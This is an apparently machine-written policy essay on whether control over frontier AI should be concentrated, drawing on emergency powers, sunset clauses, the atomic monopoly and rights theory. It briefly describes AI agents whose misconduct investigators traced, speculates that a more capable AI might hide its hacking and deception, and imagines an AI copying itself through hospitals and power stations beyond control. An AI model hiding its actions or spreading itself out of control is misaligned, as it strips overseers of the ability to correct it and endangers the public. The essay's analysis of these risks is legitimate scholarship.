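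The 2026 cases are a poor guide to far more capable AI. OpenAI's agents left 70,000 messages and files for investigators to examine, and Hugging Face noticed the attack within days. A system better than its developers at hacking and deception might leave no such evidence, so neither the public nor whoever controlled the system could rely on finding out what it had done.

The people with access also had little reason to abuse it. A bank that uses Mythos Preview to repair its software gains more by keeping its place in the programme than by attacking a competitor. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a company or a president would behave with AI that could replace an army.

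## Whether concentrated emergency powers are given back

Many people who would accept concentrated control over frontier AI think of it as temporary. They expect that a single project would lead to a treaty, or that a halt would end once researchers understood the systems better. In both cases, they assume that whoever receives emergency powers will give them back. Nobody has yet controlled AI that could replace an army, so the evidence has to come from older cases, mainly states of emergency, surveillance laws and nuclear weapons.

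### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a government do things the constitution normally forbids, such as ruling by decree or suspending basic rights. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The two political scientists explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, which show 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, and allowed for other influences such as wealth and inequality. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so its exact size probably depends on how they set up the analysis.

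An increase of 75% can still leave the risk low. Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year. In an emergency year, the chance would be 3.5%, and most short emergencies would end without harm. Over a ten-year emergency, the chance would reach 30%, compared with 18% over ten ordinary years. A plan to concentrate control over AI for decades therefore carries more of this risk than a plan to do so for a year.

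When democratic erosion did coincide with an emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86% of cases. After a failed coup in 2016, for example, Turkey's President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Voting such a leader out may not restore the old rules, because the successor also benefits from the extra powers.

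This evidence is hard to interpret because a crisis can cause both the emergency and the decline. A country with riots and a failing economy might lose its democracy even without declaring an emergency. A president who already wants to escape parliament's control is also more likely to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, since they may be a symptom of democratic decline and also make it worse.

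### Earthquakes and floods

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters because governments don't cause them to gain power. Their data covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power it gives the government in an emergency, including powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property and censor the media. They then compared death tolls, adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected.

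Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where constitutions gave governments more emergency powers, the opposite of what we would expect if those powers helped save lives. They estimate that a constitution granting one standard deviation more emergency power was associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves.

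The paper's own results give some reason to doubt this. Actually declaring an emergency made no significant difference, although that is when a government would get the powers it might misuse. Perhaps countries with generous emergency provisions are worse at rescuing people for some other reason. The paper also concludes that basic rights suffer more where emergencies are easy to declare, but its table shows no statistically significant link of this kind for either of its two human rights measures.

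The 2020 pandemic provided another test, because nearly every government faced the same danger at once. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt count 99 governments that declared an emergency by 10 May. Governments were more likely to declare one if they stood to gain more power, but also if they had more infections, even though the paper's conclusion calls the severity of the epidemic irrelevant. Governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to act against journalists. Other scholars argue that courts, parliaments and regional governments restrained national leaders fairly well.

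The evidence on terrorism is similar. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that emergencies led to more repression in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, and that countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. This may be because governments keep an emergency going when they expect more attacks. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a Chicago law review, tentatively concludes that terrorism damages democracy less through emergency powers than by encouraging governments to build up their security forces and by feeding populist politics.

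These studies measure what happens during and after emergencies, but not how long power takes to return to normal. Bjørnskov and Voigt leave that question to future research. So the studies show that emergency powers are risky and often disappointing, but provide much less evidence about how often leaders give them back.

### When an emergency ends only on paper

A government can end an emergency and keep much of the power it gained. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree indefinitely. The government lifted the emergency in June, but *COVID-19 and shrinking civic spaces* reports that a new offence of spreading false information during an emergency stayed in the criminal code, and that other changes let the government restrict movement and assembly in a future health crisis without parliament's approval.

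Governments can also get similar powers without declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt, and India's government imposed a national lockdown without involving parliament. Others declare emergencies unlawfully. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, with autocracies the more frequent offenders.

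The Roman Republic had a stricter system. Once the Senate had declared an emergency, the two consuls who normally governed could appoint a dictator to deal with it (Voigt, 2021, *Contracting for Catastrophe*). The dictator could not be a serving consul, and his term was limited to six months. The system worked for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar, each with an army loyal to him, took the office without the time limit.

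Voigt recommends that whoever uses emergency powers not decide when the emergency ends. He also mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to require a larger majority in parliament the longer an emergency lasts. Under this rule, a bare majority might be enough to approve a national AI project for its first year, but 80% of the legislature might have to approve a fifth year. A minority that distrusted the project could then end it. The project's director would have an incentive to keep that minority afraid of the danger, so the legislature would need advice from outside the project on whether the danger had passed.

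### The PATRIOT Act

A sunset clause makes a legal power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the government new powers to investigate terrorism. Most of the Act had no expiry date, but 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

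*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) follows the two powers that remained temporary and a third that Congress added in 2004.

| Power | What it allowed | The rule after it lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Business records (Section 215) | Demanding "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation | Only four kinds of business, such as car hire firms, have to hand over records, and investigators need specific facts linking the person to a foreign power |
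| Roving wiretaps | Following a target who changes phones, with help from companies the court order does not name | The order must name whoever has to help |
| "Lone wolf" | Watching a foreigner suspected of terrorism without showing a link to any group or state | Investigators must show a link to a foreign power |

Congress renewed these powers at least eight times, for periods of about five weeks to four and a half years. It kept renewing the "lone wolf" power even though the Justice Department said in 2009 that it had never used it. All three lapsed on 15 March 2020, more than 14 years after the original deadline.

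Even then, Congress did not exactly decide to give them up. The House had voted to renew them four days earlier. The Senate preferred a 77-day extension without reforms, but the House left town without passing it, according to the digital rights group EFF. In May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for an amended version of the House bill, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). President Trump then threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

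The sunset clause mattered because a deadlock in Congress would otherwise have kept the powers in place. The deadlines also gave critics some leverage. In 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, they lapsed for a day, and Congress renewed them only with new limits.

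The lapse in 2020 also had a large exception. A grandfather clause lets the government keep using the old powers in investigations that began before the deadline, or for offences committed before it. A similar exception for AI systems already in use could let a national project keep nearly everything it had built.

A sunset clause also depends on the government obeying it when it takes effect. Investigators need a judge's order to make a phone company cooperate, and the company can refuse if the law has expired. An AI project that owned its data centres might not need anyone's cooperation to continue. Buterin's weekly approvals would deal with this better, because the chips would stop working if the approvals stopped.

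### The atomic monopoly

People who favour a single AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945 and has not used one in war since. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, to make it accept international control. President Truman did not do so, even when Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

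This is real evidence of restraint by a country with a nuclear monopoly, but the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Truman could have used the bombs to destroy Soviet cities, but not to occupy the country.

American officials did consider giving up their monopoly on the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department published a plan written by David Lilienthal, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not police a simple ban, because a country could build nuclear plants for electricity and then use them to make bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could do safer work, such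 as medical research, under licence.

The authority would have spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would see it at once, so inspectors would not have to find a secret programme among thousands of legitimate ones. The other countries would also have plants of their own with which to respond.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

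The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls, and he insisted on keeping the veto. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, and Gromyko's proposal would have required the Americans to give up theirs without knowing whether it was. In December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

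A more generous offer might have failed too, since Stalin badly wanted a bomb and was unlikely to accept foreign inspectors. Still, the dispute about who should go first would recur if a country with the best AI offered to share control once its rivals had stopped, because they would have to trust it when it was furthest ahead.

### The Atomic Energy Act

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without waiting for an agreement. The Act moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and the plants that made it. It also treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovered it, and ended most cooperation with wartime allies, including Britain.

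The government gave back some of this power in 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors because it wanted a nuclear power industry. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and the secrecy rules still apply. It gave up control where others could make good use of the technology and the danger seemed manageable. Something similar could happen with AI, where commercial pressure to share would be much stronger.

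### One person's decision

Truman's first rule about atomic weapons restrained their use. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority, which took the decision away from the generals. During the Cold War, when Soviet missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, governments came to see the president's sole authority as necessary for a quick response. Today the president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress, the courts or the secretary of defence. The officers carrying it out should refuse an unlawful order, but they are trained to act within minutes.

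Elaine Scarry, a professor at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that one person's power to launch nuclear weapons is incompatible with democracy. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that representatives have to debate the reasons in public. A conventional war also needs many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, since one person can kill millions before anyone has debated or refused. Scarry wants to abolish the weapons, and does not think electing better presidents would solve the problem, because the people would still have no say.

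One answer is that voters have in a sense consented to the system, because Congress has paid for nuclear weapons for eighty years and could have changed the rules at any time. But Scarry reads the Constitution as requiring consent to a particular war, which is different from agreeing in advance to let a president decide. The need for speed is also a weak argument for letting a president strike first, since there may be days or months to consult Congress. Since 2016 Representative Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have proposed requiring a declaration of war before any nuclear first strike, but Congress has not passed their bill, and the rule that Truman made in a few days in 1945 remains in place after the end of both World War II and the Cold War.

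### What non-proliferation achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. This is largely because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

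The first part of this bargain has worked much better than the second. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises has given up its weapons. The treaty originally had a kind of sunset clause, because its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises about disarmament. As a result, countries without nuclear weapons lost their best opportunity to demand that the nuclear powers keep their word.

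South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It dismantled six around 1990, when the Soviet threat was fading and its white government expected to lose power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on their territory, though they never had full control of them.

The nuclear record therefore supports the hope that a few holders of a dangerous technology can keep others from acquiring it and avoid using it themselves, though luck also played a part, since false alarms brought the superpowers close to war more than once. The record gives little support to the hope that the holders will later give up their position.

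### How AI differs from the bomb

Some features of the nuclear case apply well to AI. Both technologies need scarce equipment that inspectors can look for, and in both the leading country has a reason to delay sharing control. The Soviet bomb also arrived sooner than many American officials expected, partly because of spies. But the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the estimated American lead over China in AI is closer to six months.

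AI is also useful in nearly every industry. Most countries could go without nuclear weapons and have equally good hospitals and factories, but going without frontier AI might mean slower medical research and a poorer economy. Countries would therefore be less willing to agree to this and would want much more in return. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan also relied on separating dangerous work from safe work, which is harder when a single general-purpose model can do both.

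An AI model is harder to guard than a nuclear weapon, and giving one up is harder to verify, because it can be copied. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium. A thief who stole a model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. When South Africa disarmed, inspectors could compare the uranium it declared with the records of its enrichment plant. If an AI project said it had deleted its best model, nobody could be sure that no copy remained. Inspectors could count the project's chips to work out the most copies it could run, but they could not prove that it had none.

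The other difference is that AI may replace the people rulers depend on. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot collect taxes, read citizens' messages or arrest a judge. In 1974 Richard Nixon told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and, within half an hour, tens of millions of people would be dead. He resigned that August because the Supreme Court had ordered him to hand over his tapes and his own party had told him that he would lose an impeachment trial. AI systems that could do the work of his officials, police and soldiers might have helped him resist the court and his party, which his nuclear authority could not do.

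## Whether lower risk can justify the loss of rights and consent

Leaders often keep the powers they receive in an emergency. A country might still accept that risk if it thought leaving frontier AI in many hands was more dangerous. Comparing the two risks is partly arithmetic. Some people would refuse to make this calculation because they hold self-government sacred, and several philosophers give reasons for refusing that do not depend on anyone's feelings.

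### The break-even point

One way to decide is to compare expected harm, which is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of control to AI. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if many parties hold frontier AI, and s the chance if only a few do. Let t₀ be the chance of lasting tyranny with many holders, and t the chance with few. Let w be how bad tyranny would be compared with catastrophe, so w is 0.5 if tyranny is half as bad.

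The expected harm is r + wt₀ with many holders and s + wt with few. Concentrating control is therefore better only if

r − s > w(t − t₀).

The left side is the risk of catastrophe that concentration removes, and the right side is the risk of tyranny it adds, adjusted for how bad tyranny would be.

Suppose r is 10%, s is 4%, t is 8% and t₀ is 2%. Concentration then lowers the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by six. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the added risk counts as three points, so concentration reduces total expected harm. If the two are equally bad, total expected harm stays the same.

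These figures assume that the few holders are careful. If haste or secrecy made them more likely to lose control of their AI, s would be higher and concentration would do worse. The table keeps the other three chances the same.

| Chance of catastrophe with few holders (s) | Tyranny half as bad (w = 0.5) | Equally bad (w = 1) | Twice as bad (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Concentration wins by 3 points | Tie | Loses by 6 points |
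| 7% | Tie | Loses by 3 points | Loses by 9 points |
| 9% | Loses by 2 points | Loses by 5 points | Loses by 11 points |

The formula can also compare different kinds of control. Suppose an international inspectorate could only switch off data centres, and that this power would remove three points of catastrophe risk and add half a point of tyranny risk. It would remove half as much catastrophe risk as the few holders in the first example, but it would still be worthwhile unless tyranny were more than six times as bad as catastrophe. A weaker power can therefore be the better choice even if it prevents fewer catastrophes.

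### How bad tyranny would be

Nobody can measure w, because it depends on people's values and on which catastrophe and which tyranny they have in mind. The survivors of a pandemic that killed a billion people could rebuild, whereas a tyranny that never ended would take away every later generation's freedom, so someone could reasonably put w above 1. If the catastrophe is extinction and the ruler is as kind as Seth Herd expects, w might be close to zero.

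Some catastrophes closely resemble tyranny. The permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, for example, could happen without any attack or disaster, as people gradually handed decisions to AI. An ordinary citizen might find living under AI systems she cannot overrule much like living under five people she cannot overrule. Someone who mainly fears this kind of loss of control should probably set w near 1, unless he has reason to think human rulers would treat people better.

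### How little anyone knows about the chances

The four chances are easier to define than w, but not much easier to estimate. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, while experts put it at about 6%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). These figures cover every cause, not only AI, and they predate most of the recent progress in AI.

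The size of the extinction risk matters because no policy can remove more risk than there is. If the chance of extinction is 1%, an AI project that eliminated it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by less than one percentage point. At 6%, the limit would be six points.

There is even less evidence for the other estimates. Frontier AI development has never been concentrated in a single project, so there are no results from which to estimate s, and estimates of t rest largely on intuition. If we can conclude only that concentration would remove between one and ten percentage points of catastrophe risk and add between one and ten points of tyranny risk, the break-even value of w could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10. People who favor very different policies could all claim that the calculation supports them.

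Even a precise estimate can be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, she gives the chance if her argument is sound. Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose engineers calculate that a project's AI has a 0.1% chance of escaping control. If there is a 5% chance that they have made a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.6%. Most of that risk comes from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly help.

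Writers at Breakthrough Journal, who have long criticised environmentalists' predictions of disaster, want people to examine how a catastrophe would happen before they trust a numerical estimate of its risk. A 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also make more warheads. But they add that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived, so doubts about extinction do not show that r is small.

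In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch object to using such estimates to set policy at all. They write that surveys of AI scientists collect personal opinions, unlike repeated coin tosses, which produce frequencies people can observe. Turning those opinions into percentages makes them look more reliable than they are. People then tend to leave rights out of the calculation because rights are harder to count than deaths. They also suggest that violating rights could erode democracy and leave countries less able to cooperate against real dangers. If so, concentrating control might raise s as well as t.

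A government that refuses to calculate still faces these problems, because it must either restrict frontier AI or leave it alone. The formula is more useful for exposing people's assumptions than for choosing a policy. For example, anyone who supports a single project and thinks tyranny is as bad as catastrophe must believe that the project would remove more risk than it added, and critics can ask why. Müller and Spielkamp themselves are open to borrowing quantitative methods, as long as people do not lose sight of justice and autonomy.

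### Rights as limits on what anyone may do

Better estimates would not persuade someone who thinks the formula leaves out what matters most. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have rights that others may not violate, even to bring about a better result. He called these rights side constraints because they limit what anyone may do to achieve any goal.

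Suppose a mob will kill ten innocent people unless the sheriff hangs one innocent man. If the right to life were a goal, the sheriff should hang him, because that would leave the fewest people dead. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains that we do not usually think about rights this way. We think the sheriff must not hang an innocent man, whatever the mob does, though the notes add that this does not prove we are right.

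Nozick's reason is that people are separate from one another. A woman may accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When the sheriff hangs a man to save ten others, the man gets nothing in return. Nozick says society is not a larger being that accepts a loss for its own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, can hold that less suffering is better than more, whoever suffers, without believing in any such being.

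Side constraints are a stronger objection to a state monopoly on frontier AI than to a private one. If a government forbids a university to train a model, or seizes its computers, it uses force against people who may have harmed nobody. If a company builds the best model with its own money and refuses to share it, Nozick would probably see no violation, because nobody else has a right to the company's property. The company might still gain as much power over everyone as a government would have.

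But side constraints also apply to developers. Nozick allows some actions that interfere with other people without their consent if the person responsible compensates them, as when a driver pays for a fence he has knocked down. He requires consent where compensation is impossible, as it is for people who are killed. On this reasoning, a laboratory with a 10% chance of killing everyone would need everyone's permission, and a government that stopped it would be protecting rights. A trusted project with a 4% chance would need the same permission. Taken strictly, side constraints seem to support halting frontier AI rather than letting either a few groups or many control it.

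Taken that strictly, Nozick's side constraints would also ban driving, which puts pedestrians at a small risk of death without their consent. His theory must therefore permit people to impose some level of risk on one another, and that level can't be derived from the fact that people are separate. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes the related criticism that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". It may be wrong to treat a researcher as merely a means to other people's safety, but it does not follow that she must never bear any burden for it.

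Uncertainty about who would be harmed raises another difficulty. The blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* summarises a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk about a train that will kill two people unless someone pushes a third person off a bridge to stop it. All three are hidden in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three. Each of them therefore has a selfish reason to want it pushed, even though a believer in side constraints would normally forbid it.

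Restricting frontier AI could resemble the suitcases if it cut everyone's chance of dying from 10% to 4%, because nobody knows in advance whom a catastrophe would kill. But people would know a good deal about whom the restriction would harm. Those harmed would include scientists whose laboratories lost their licences and countries that the project excluded, and the people in charge of the project would know they were not among them. The argument from self-interest therefore supports a rule that binds everybody, including its authors, more strongly than one that gives its authors control.

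In a footnote, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says that he hopes largely to avoid the question. Supporters of concentrated control cannot avoid it, because the catastrophe many of them fear is human extinction. Nozick's theory fairly clearly forbids a government from seizing laboratories to prevent online fraud, but it leaves open whether a government may seize them to prevent extinction.

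### Exceptions for catastrophe

Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, have answered Nozick's question differently. Roman Catholic moral theology, for example, has traditionally held that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person (McNaughton and Rawling, *Deontological ethics*, 2011). Other deontologists allow exceptions when breaking a rule is the only way to avoid catastrophe. In threshold deontology, a rule forbids certain acts only up to a certain point (Rawling, *Deontology*).

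Different rights can have different thresholds for how much danger justifies limiting them. Few people think there is an absolute right to train an AI system, and governments already restrict work on explosives and dangerous viruses to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. The threshold for limiting chip sales might therefore be low. Taking away a population's ability to remove its rulers is much worse, so only a far greater danger could justify it. A project that began by limiting chip sales but could lead to the loss of that ability would need to meet the higher threshold or include safeguards to prevent that outcome.

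The legal theorist Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports his charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc", added in desperation to save a theory from its worst counterexamples. Suppose a government may imprison one innocent researcher only if doing so saves at least 1,000 lives. It would have to leave her free if imprisoning her would save 999 people, but could imprison her to save 1,000. It is hard to see why one more life should make that difference.

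A threshold deontologist can answer that many useful distinctions have no exact boundary. One grain of sand is clearly not a heap and a million grains can be, even though nobody can say how many grains it takes. Similarly, stopping a few scams clearly does not justify ending democracy, even if nobody can say exactly what would. This answer is reasonable for extreme cases, but much of the debate about AI concerns intermediate risks, where the people who set the threshold would have a lot of discretion.

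Thresholds are also hard to apply when the danger is uncertain. Suppose someone would accept a violation of rights to save a million lives. If she multiplies the number of possible deaths by their probability, a policy that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 8,000 saves a million lives on average. Even if the risk is only 1%, as the superforecasters estimated, a policy that removed an eightieth of it would meet her threshold. Rights would then give people hardly any protection against policies justified by claims about extinction.

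If she instead requires the catastrophe to be more likely than not, a 10% chance of extinction would not justify the violation, even though the expected death toll would be about 800 million. In this case, how she treats probability matters far more than whether her threshold is one million lives or ten million. Neither version seems quite right, and a rule between them would need a second threshold for probability.

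Some people defend firm limits without being deontologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that some consequentialists judge rules by their results, and single acts only by whether they follow the best rules. They could support a fixed rule against giving anyone irreversible power, because the public cannot easily tell true alarms from false ones. But how well this rule would work depends on how often leaders would be mistaken or dishonest, so defending it still requires some of the facts that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

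### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer set out stricter conditions for an exception. He holds that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than losing an ordinary war, such as the enslavement or murder of a whole people.

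Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks it may have been defensible when Britain stood almost alone against the Nazis and had no other way to strike at Germany. By 1945 Britain was no longer in that position, but the bombing had become much heavier, and most of its victims died after the emergency had passed. Walzer also thinks that leaders who break the rules in a supreme emergency still do wrong and bear the guilt for it, even when breaking them was necessary.

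An AI emergency could meet Walzer's conditions. Suppose an AI system is copying itself through hospitals and power stations, and engineers expect to lose all control of it within three days. The danger is close, it could kill millions of people, and the courts may be too slow. The president might be justified in ordering companies to switch off their data centres, even if the law gave her no such power. But the emergency would not justify keeping the best AI for her government for the next thirty years.

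Most arguments for a single project concern a danger that is some way off, so they meet the condition that the danger be extreme more easily than the condition that it be imminent. Supporters can reply with Bostrom's point that a system of control takes years to build, so a government that waited until the danger was imminent might be unable to stop it.

One answer is to count a danger as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. This makes sense if a treaty takes five years to negotiate and the disaster is five years away. But it weakens the protection Walzer's condition was supposed to provide, because a laboratory could claim every year that this was the last chance. Officials can check whether machines are failing today far more easily than they can check a forecast about 2031. The further away the danger is, the stronger the reason to use ordinary laws, since there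 is still time to pass them.

An emergency can also last indefinitely. Walzer thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, since each superpower could destroy the other at any time. He reluctantly accepted threats of retaliation as a deterrent, but wanted governments to keep looking for an alternative. If frontier AI creates a similar condition, a small group could use his reasoning to justify keeping control for as long as the technology exists. The group would have a better claim if it were visibly working to make its control unnecessary, for example by paying for air filters or developing ways to verify a treaty.

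Walzer's argument is also about leaders who act for a political community. The director of an AI company represents no one except perhaps its owners. He would need no special authority to shut down his own system if he found it dangerous, but to shut down everyone else's he would need the authority of a government, which he does not have.

### Power that nobody abuses

The objections so far would be weaker if a small group gained control without violating anyone's rights and then ruled well. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks the group's power could still be wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes, without having to respect her interests or opinions. He dominates her even if he is kind and never interferes, because she depends on his goodwill.

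Suppose one company controls the only AI capable of running a modern hospital and provides it free to every country. Its director has never cut anyone off, but she could, and nobody could stop her. A health minister who disagrees with her about tax or human rights may keep quiet for fear of losing access. His citizens have then lost some freedom, even though the director has only helped them.

Pettit argues that a law can limit citizens' choices without dominating them if they can control and challenge it. An elected government could therefore license frontier AI without dominating anyone if courts, journalists and voters could in practice force it to change its policy. Pettit also worries about domination by private people and companies. If any of 10,000 people could release a deadly virus whenever they liked, everyone else would live at their mercy, and a government that took away this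 power might leave people freer.

His theory is easier to combine with the break-even formula than Nozick's, because Pettit thinks governments should reduce domination as much as they can. The formula counts tyranny only if it happens, whereas domination begins as soon as somebody has power that nobody can check. To include it, one could add a cost d to the side of the few holders, so that concentration wins only if

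r − s > w(t − t₀) + d.

In the example with w at 0.5, concentration won by three points. It would lose if living under an unaccountable holder were as bad as a 4% chance of catastrophe. But d might be small if courts and voters could check the holder, and it could even be negative if thousands of criminals would otherwise have the same power.

Critics of Pettit think he gives too much importance to power that almost nobody will ever use. Someone whose neighbour could attack them at any time may still feel perfectly free if they know he almost certainly won't. But people living under whoever controls frontier AI may have no good way to find out how that controller will behave. Laws and police also restrain the neighbour, but they might be unable to restrain someone who controls superhuman AI.

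### Who has the right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from ruling well. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who studies the power that technology companies and AI systems have over people, argues that power must be exercised in the right way and by the right people, as well as for a good purpose.

A small group might use its power for a good purpose but without fair procedures or the authority to decide. For example, a laboratory might use its AI to stop a pandemic but decide by secret rules which countries to help first. The countries helped last would not know the reasons and could not appeal, and nobody would have chosen the laboratory to make the decision. Lazar thinks that people who govern others owe them explanations, so that the governed can judge whether the power over them is justified. A secret project could not provide these explanations, however good its decisions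 were.

An elected government has a better claim to authority, but mainly over its own citizens. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and almost none of them can vote there. An American project that decided how the whole world could use frontier AI would need some other source of authority over them, such as a treaty their governments had freely signed. Even American voters may have chosen a president for reasons unrelated to AI.

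Another tradition ties the right to rule more closely to good results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is usually legitimate if obeying it helps people act on their own reasons better than deciding for themselves would. Most people would do well to obey a competent engineer who says a bridge is unsafe, and a supporter of a single project could say the same about dangerous models. But Raz thought this applies only where getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself, and opponents could reply that people should decide for themselves what kind of society to live in. His view would therefore support letting experts test whether a model can design a virus more than letting them decide what everybody may do with AI.

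The present system also lacks consent, since the public never voted to let OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors build systems that the companies' own leaders describe as dangerous. Adding more companies would not change that. The charge of illegitimacy therefore supports any arrangement that gives the people at risk a real say, whether it has few holders or many.

### Experts who define the danger

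Somebody still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how much risk is acceptable. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) warn against leaving these decisions to the small group of scholars who study threats to humanity. They say much of the field follows a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that future beings with enhanced minds and bodies could live far better lives than people do now, that more total well-being is always better, and that effects on the distant future should often matter most.

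These beliefs influence what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach what he calls technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, and only some of those would accept that more total well-being is always better.

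The definition can also change the value of w. If trillions of people might live in the future, extinction would be so bad that a cruel dictatorship lasting only a century would hardly count. Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Someone who accepted this could justify almost any temporary loss of liberty if it made extinction slightly less likely.

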